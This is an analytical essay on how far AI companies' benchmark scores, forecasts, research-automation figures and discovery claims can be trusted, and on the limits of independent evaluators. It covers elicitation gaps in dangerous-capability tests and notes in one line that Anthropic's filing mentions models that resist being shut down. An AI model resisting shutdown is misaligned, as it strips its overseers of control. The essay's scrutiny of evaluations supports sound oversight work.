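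Readers could correct for differences in test settings if companies published them. *Evaluation Cards* examined a collection of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature (how random the model's answers are) or the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the company and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records included an average of 16.6% of these details, and the companies' records included none. The collection relies heavily on automatic extraction, so it may have missed settings that a company mentioned only in a footnote.

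Most scores also can't be compared, because only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. That party is often a leaderboard rather than the company. Results that come only from companies are most common on agentic tests (15.1%) and general tests (12.5%), and rare on safety tests (0.8%). Outside checks are therefore scarcest on agentic tests, where the harness can change the score most.

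How often the parties disagree depends on which results are compared. *Evaluation Cards* found that results differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, but in 94 of the 181 groups of results (52%) where different organisations had used the same measure. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these disagreements are probably noise.

### The choice of tests

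A company can publish accurate scores and still give a flattering picture through its choice of benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found that 38.5% of the benchmarks in 2025 release announcements appeared in only one release. The announcements probably show only part of what each company tested. Companies also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, sometimes from one of their own releases to the next. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve more to tell a story of progress than to measure it. They studied only announcements, and system cards may contain less flattering results.

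The tests increasingly come from industry. Of the people who wrote the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks from 2025 that Western companies highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%.

To measure the effect of a company's choice of benchmarks, a tester has to fix a list of benchmarks before seeing any results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On its own list, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

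| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing public software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 46% | 32% |

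The last three do not appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. A check like Epoch's would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though DeepSeek's selection of tests made its model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did.

DeepSeek may have picked the benchmarks that suited it, but it could not have reported PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Another explanation is that V4 is better at well-known public tests than at unfamiliar work, because developers practise on such tests or because the questions have leaked into the training data. CAISI's choice of benchmarks also affects the result, and as a US government body it has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. However, it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results.

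CAISI found a similar pattern two months later with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, but on PortBench the model scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal in ability to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on three mathematics tests without a one-paragraph prompt supplied by Z.ai, a difference comparable to the average gap in the SPAR study.

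Z.ai published nothing on its model's hacking ability, its resistance to attackers who try to take it over, or its refusal of dangerous requests. CAISI's results in these three areas were mixed, which suggests that companies don't stay silent only about bad results. GLM was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking and probably harder to take over than the others, though it trailed the leading American models on both. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai may have published nothing because it didn't run these tests.

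Even on a fair selection of tests, a model that a company calls "state of the art" may have only a slightly higher average than its competitors. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* examined whether the leaders on ten public benchmarks were ahead by a meaningful margin, were ahead on most tasks, and would stay ahead if one set of questions were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these checks. The lead often came from a few unusual sets of questions.

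### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model, and said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Other models solved about 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said the result came from internal tests "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 could use a lot of computing power on each problem. The figure was probably an upper limit.

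Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 released in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. Epoch used a newer set of problems, and the released model had less computing power to work with, so its score and the announced one could both be correct. But many people who heard the announcement would have expected the released model to solve a quarter of the problems.

OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement. The access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or solutions, but it makes o3's 25% score weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the same score on problems the company had never seen.

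In early 2025, a forecaster predicting what customers would soon be able to use should have discounted the 25% score heavily. That discount would have been a mistake in a forecast of where the technology was heading, because the internal result showed what was possible at high cost, and costs were falling. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier.

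### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from anonymous models. Meta disclosed in a note in the announcement that it had earned this ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

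The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but Meta's readers took them as votes for the released model, and few would have guessed how much the difference between the two mattered. Meta had also had many chances to learn what voters liked from the 27 private versions that Singh and colleagues counted.

Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said after leaving that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). He had been senior enough for his account to carry weight. Yet in Epoch's comparison on GPQA Diamond, Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points above Epoch's, well within the margin of error. Readers who relied on that close match would have had false confidence in Meta's results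 on another benchmark.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote in its announcement that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores at the time in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is neutral between companies, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

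An independent body measured both figures, so company exaggeration doesn't explain the gap between them. The higher figure is useful for judging whether any AI system can now solve these environments, while the lower one is the fair comparison with other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. Comparing 99.9% with 30.2% would credit the model with 37 points that came from the harness. Even the lower score is rapid progress since March, when the foundation released the benchmark and the best models scored about 0.5%.

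### Scores that change after release

Release-day figures can also change, as they did in OpenAI's announcement of Astra. The company posted the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it and posted it again with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies of the page.

| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of false statements (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
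| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's score on the mathematics test stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15 within roughly a day as Fable's score changed. The test has only 43 problems, each worth 2.3 points, so the drop in Fable's score amounts to about four problems.

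OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of available performance. It also said that the reasons for withdrawing the post were unrelated to the scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and settings are still changing. Some of the revisions helped Anthropic, raising the scores of both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on a healthcare test.

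Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were less satisfied, noting that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that Astra's system card gave hardly any detail about the test for false statements, including how many questions it contained. According to a note on the announcement, each score was the maximum at any level of effort, so the scores already reflect some selection of the best result. The episode suggests that forecasters should ignore differences of a few points on the first day and record the date on which they copied a score, though it does not prove that OpenAI was seeking favourable numbers.

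### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Companies have an incentive to underestimate rather than overestimate a model when they test whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, because a high score may require expensive safeguards or delay a release. Critics of the reports that companies published in the first half of 2025 say that the results did not support the conclusions and, separately, that the tests understated what the models could do.

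Even accurate scores are hard to interpret when a company doesn't explain how they support its conclusions. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. It described one as nearly saturated, and on the other three its models matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 was below the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and did not explain what score would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not say what they meant or which of them decided the outcome.

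A company might reasonably reply that its judgement rests on more than the published scores, including experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and that publishing full details could help an attacker. But readers still have to rely on the company's judgement, so the scores add little independent support.

The second complaint concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the older version. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older version was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Separately, researchers repeated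 some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Counting only the best of eight tries would exaggerate the model's ability in an ordinary product score. It may be the right measure for a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, as long as they can recognise it. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic originally planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries,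 reasoning that such a model could probably be improved easily, but it later reported single attempts on AI research tasks.

These examples were chosen by critics, so they show that large underestimates occur but not how often. They also concern models now more than a year old. Since then, companies have sometimes avoided the problem by taking precautions before they had proof of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule them out, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Unlike a decision to release a model without extra safeguards, these precautions do not depend on a low test score being right.

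Forecasters can use a likelihood ratio to judge how much a low score should reassure them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that a model without it would fail the company's test 95% of the time. If the company draws out the model's abilities well enough that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%. If this elicitation is so poor that a capable model would fail half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 12%.

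Which test score to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. OpenAI considered changing GPT-5.6 Sol's revised score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher result came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. The lower score would make the comparison between products fairer, but 11.5% is the better guide to what the model could do for someone with full access to it.

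## Companies' forecasts and reports on their own work

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark at any time, but they can check a forecast only once it falls due, and by then people often disagree about what it meant. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not specify whose code he meant, or whether to count scripts that engineers run once and throw away as well as the lines they merge into a shared codebase.

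Three assessments of the forecast were all negative, though they interpreted it differently. Six months after the forecast, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that it had not come true for software developers in general. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used the interpretation most favorable to Amodei, that he meant Anthropic's own code, and still judged him wrong. Redwood, an AI safety group, estimated that seven months after the forecast AI wrote roughly half of the lines of code Anthropic merged, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Readers can't check this estimate either, because it relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

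A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged it more generously, saying that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code by then. Its author had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it.

In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood was more troubled by these statements than by the missed deadline, and concluded that readers should not put much trust in his offhand remarks, even on simple questions of fact. Amodei was right about the direction of change but too early on the date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast.

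One such miss should count only modestly against a forecaster. Redwood interpreted "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A common scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Amodei's penalty is then 1.5 bits, and a sceptic who had given failure 80% would get 0.3 bits. The 1.2-bit difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.35, or 2.3. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should now give the sceptic about a 70% chance. It would take several misses of this kind to justify ignoring Amodei's forecasts.

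### Forecasts with a date

Sarma and colleagues note that most past predictions about AI timelines were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. The cases below are therefore not a random sample. Each is a forecast or plan from a technology company or its leader, with a date and a reasonably clear target. Reporters like to revisit bold forecasts, so these cases probably include more misses than a complete record would.

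| Who and when | Forecast or plan | Due | Outcome | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | Missed by years | Anyone |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Anthropic, for its own code |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, April 2025 | AI does "maybe half the development" on one project | April 2026 | Unknown outside Meta | Meta |
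| OpenAI, plan for 2025 | A billion weekly ChatGPT users | End of 2025 | About seven months late | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, plan for capacity | Tenfold growth in a year | 2026 | Far exceeded in the first quarter | Anthropic and its auditors |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet due | Disputed in advance |
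| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | September 2027 | Not yet due | Unclear |

Musk's forecast is the easiest to check, because outsiders can count the robotaxis. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, for a small group of invited riders and with an employee in each car. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's forecast, which contains both "probably" and "maybe", so even Meta's own records might not show whether it came true.

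A company can set a target and also decide whether it has met it, as OpenAI did with its research intern. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that were only four to eight hours long. The system may still be very useful, but a forecaster should count this as a weaker success than one an outsider had confirmed.

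AI companies have grown both more slowly and more quickly than they planned. iXBT.com reported that ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users in July 2026, about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Anthropic had prepared for tenfold growth in a year, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clubic.

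In that second miss, Anthropic's planners were badly wrong about one quarter but fairly close about the full year. A growth rate of 80 times a year means that revenue tripled in one quarter, and few companies could keep that up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that third-quarter revenue rose 45% on the previous quarter, or about 4.4 times at an annual rate. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German investors' page, puts third-quarter revenue at a little over twelve times the figure a year earlier.

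Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI will be harder to settle than any of these. The company described these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. If a model proves new theorems but cannot do laboratory work, people could disagree about whether the forecast came true. Redwood worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit a missed forecast, and asked it to publish forecasts for the next three to twelve months with clear scoring rules.

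### Research automation measured from the inside

Some company statements describe the present but are as hard to check as a forecast. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

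The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of automation. No measured work reached level AL5, and more than 90% was at the collaboration level or above.

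Bias in the ratings is a bigger problem than chance. Even if the 378 detailed categories were the whole sample and counted equally, the standard error would be only about 2 percentage points. But at least 64% of the work was collaborative but not led by Claude, so a slightly more lenient rating standard could classify much of it as led by Claude. If Anthropic applied the scale in the same way to both months, such a bias would make the level wrong but could still leave the trend visible. The rise from under 1% to 26% would then be better evidence than the 26% itself. Outsiders could estimate the bias by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks.

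Anthropic partly admits the faults in its other measures. It reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Decoder reports that the median employee in a company survey claimed to be four times as productive, an estimate Anthropic also considered somewhat high.

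Surveys of this kind can also contain plain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. Its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

A forecast depends most on whether this help makes AI itself improve faster. Anthropic sets a formal threshold for that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

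| Date in 2026 | Document | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Faster because of AI, but not believed to be doubled |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling |
| Autumn | Anthropic's share prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |

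The August position comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the 1.9 figure compares growth since October 2025 with growth before then, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to build models had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to AI. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks.

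METR also compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A forecaster who lowered every Anthropic claim about AI progress by a fixed amount would have made this one less accurate. As with tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had a reason to understate progress, because faster progress brings it closer to a threshold that it has promised to act on. Part of the gap between August and November also arose because Anthropic finished training two more internal models in between.

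Readers have to take METR's word for much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up as well.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how that could be true even if progress is running 1.9 times as fast. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three to double the total from two units to four.

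Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments has not sped up, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour, then raises it to about 10 because researchers who move faster also run out of easy ideas sooner.

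Cotra notes that this fits the staff's estimate of 12 well, but her model would also fit many other estimates. The same steps turn METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 into a labour gain of 4 to 21 times, before any allowance for harder ideas, so the earlier survey's median of 4 would have fitted too. Her argument resolves an apparent contradiction, but it does not confirm that staff are 12 times as productive.

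### Claims of discovery

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. The model had done a useful literature search, but readers had taken the post to mean that it had solved the problems itself.

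OpenAI's later mathematical claims came with much better evidence. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, both famous subjects in mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

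A Lean proof leaves little room for error in the reasoning. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and Lean does not check whether somebody proved it earlier. The Erdős claim was wrong about novelty. For the October manuscripts, a forecaster can give the formal proofs a lot of weight as evidence that the model reasons correctly, but should wait for specialists to review them before counting them as discoveries. The number 722 is also little help in estimating how often the model fails, unless OpenAI reveals how many problems it attempted.

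No program can check a laboratory discovery the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Confirming that the enzymes work as described would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about who contributed what. An outsider would need to see what the scientists told Claude and what Claude added. If most of the idea came from the Copenhagen group, the case is good evidence that Claude can help experts, but not that it can replace them.

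### What a false statement costs

Under US securities law, a company leader faces little legal risk for predicting too much, but more for misstating a present fact. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, covers materially false statements made knowingly or recklessly in connection with buying or selling shares. Courts usually treat vague enthusiasm as "puffery", which no reasonable investor relies on. Congress also gave listed companies a safe harbour for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

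The rules are strictest for a company that is about to list its shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The safe harbour for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had reason to word its prospectus carefully, which gives particular weight to its statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though "may" still protects the company if the acceleration stalls. Cotra thinks the wording was too cautious and that METR's findings show Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

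Warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they look. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that resist being shut down. But investors can sue over a risk the company left out, and rarely over one it included needlessly, so a careful lawyer would list these dangers even if they were remote. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists are common. Anthropic's is long even so, at 93 of 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. The blogger thezvi thought the filing played down the danger, because it treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business risk.

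US authorities have acted against some false claims about AI, known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. Both cases were about whether a company used AI as it claimed, which investigators can establish from records. A claim that Claude "leads" at a task is a matter of judgement, so a court would find it much harder to call it false.

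California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits the largest AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably deter a company of its size more than the fine does. The law does not cover most claims about productivity or scientific discovery.

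Redwood similarly distinguished between Anthropic's documents and its leaders' remarks. It was willing to believe specific and precise claims in system cards, because more people check them before release, but it distrusted what Amodei said in interviews. A formal document can still mislead through its overall emphasis, as the understated August report did.

### Capital spending as evidence

Companies' spending also reveals something about what they expect, and very large investments are harder to dismiss than speeches. Sarma and colleagues note that large technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

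Anthropic's computing contracts are good evidence that it expects demand, but much weaker evidence that it expects AGI soon. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. That is about $37 billion a year, a little over half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If thezvi's estimate of roughly $800 billion in total commitments is right, Anthropic needs revenue to keep growing, but none of this requires AI that surpasses people at most work.

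Sarma and colleagues also object that spending and forecasts support each other. The firms with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts. They use the forecasts to justify the investment, and observers then treat the investment as confirmation of the forecasts. Firms may also be motivated to spend less by confidence than by fear of a rival or a lack of comparably attractive uses for their cash.

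A simple calculation shows how little confidence fear of a rival requires. Suppose a company would waste $100 billion on data centres if transformative AI does not arrive, but would lose $1 trillion in value if it does arrive and a competitor gets there first. Building is worthwhile if

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 100

where p is the probability that such AI arrives, and the sums are in billions of dollars. The condition holds for any p above about 9%. An outsider who sees the company build can infer that its managers put the chance above 9%, but not that they think it likely.

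Spending on data centres also helps cause the progress it seems to predict, because more computing power makes better models possible. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, which chipmakers adopted as a schedule and worked to meet. A forecaster should include new data centres as a cause of progress, but counting them again as independent expert opinion that progress will come would exaggerate the evidence.

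### The case for listening to insiders

People inside AI companies see models months before anyone else. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and account for much of the measured acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the data from public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

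Well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Company insiders had been warning publicly that progress was accelerating. In thezvi's view, people shocked by METR's report should have paid more attention to those warnings, since the insiders were reacting to the same evidence METR later saw.

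The warnings deserved less weight if insiders often sound the same when nothing unusual is happening. In 2025, Amodei gave a date for AI-written code that was too early even for his own company. Insiders also have money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. People who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to join an AI company and stay there, so agreement among its employees is less informative than agreement among people who did not choose to work at the same place.

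Insiders don't all agree either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Private information evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and METR reported that this was true of much of the evidence Anthropic redacted.

Forecasters can learn more from insiders by separating what insiders have seen from what they expect. An employee who reports that an internal model finished a week-long project is making a claim that others can test once the model is released. If internal models are about six months ahead of public ones, that report is excellent evidence about products released in the next six months. The same employee's forecast for 2030 relies on those six months of extra knowledge and several years of guesswork, so it deserves only slightly more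 weight than a well-informed outsider's forecast.

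## Independent evaluators and their limits

Outside evaluators can check some of what insiders say, but they often need a company's permission to see the evidence or publish their findings. Four evaluators appear often in AI forecasts, and they differ in who funds them and how much they depend on the companies.

| Evaluator | Main work | Money | What it needs from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests how much models can do unaided, and reviews companies' risk reports | Donations | Unreleased models, internal data and interviews for its deeper reviews |
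| Epoch AI | Runs benchmarks and collects data on AI trends | Mostly grants, plus work for AI companies and others | Little, for released models |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Runs the ARC-AGI puzzles and verifies scores on them | Donations | A way to run the model on problems the company hasn't seen |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for dangerous abilities | UK taxpayers | Voluntary access, sometimes before release |

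According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, and its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An AI company can therefore withdraw METR's access to its models but can't cut METR's budget.

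Epoch AI publishes a list of its larger donations. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million, about 96% of it from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch also works for the companies whose models it tests. It developed the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it seeks full editorial independence in such projects and discloses sponsorship, though it did so late for o3 and FrontierMath. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success.

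### What a company can block, delay or see first

Anyone can test a model and publish the result once it is on sale, but tests of unreleased models usually come with conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential information, and it reports that it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same review for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

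UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, where Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information.

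| Arrangement | Does the company approve publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's test of a released model | No | Nothing |
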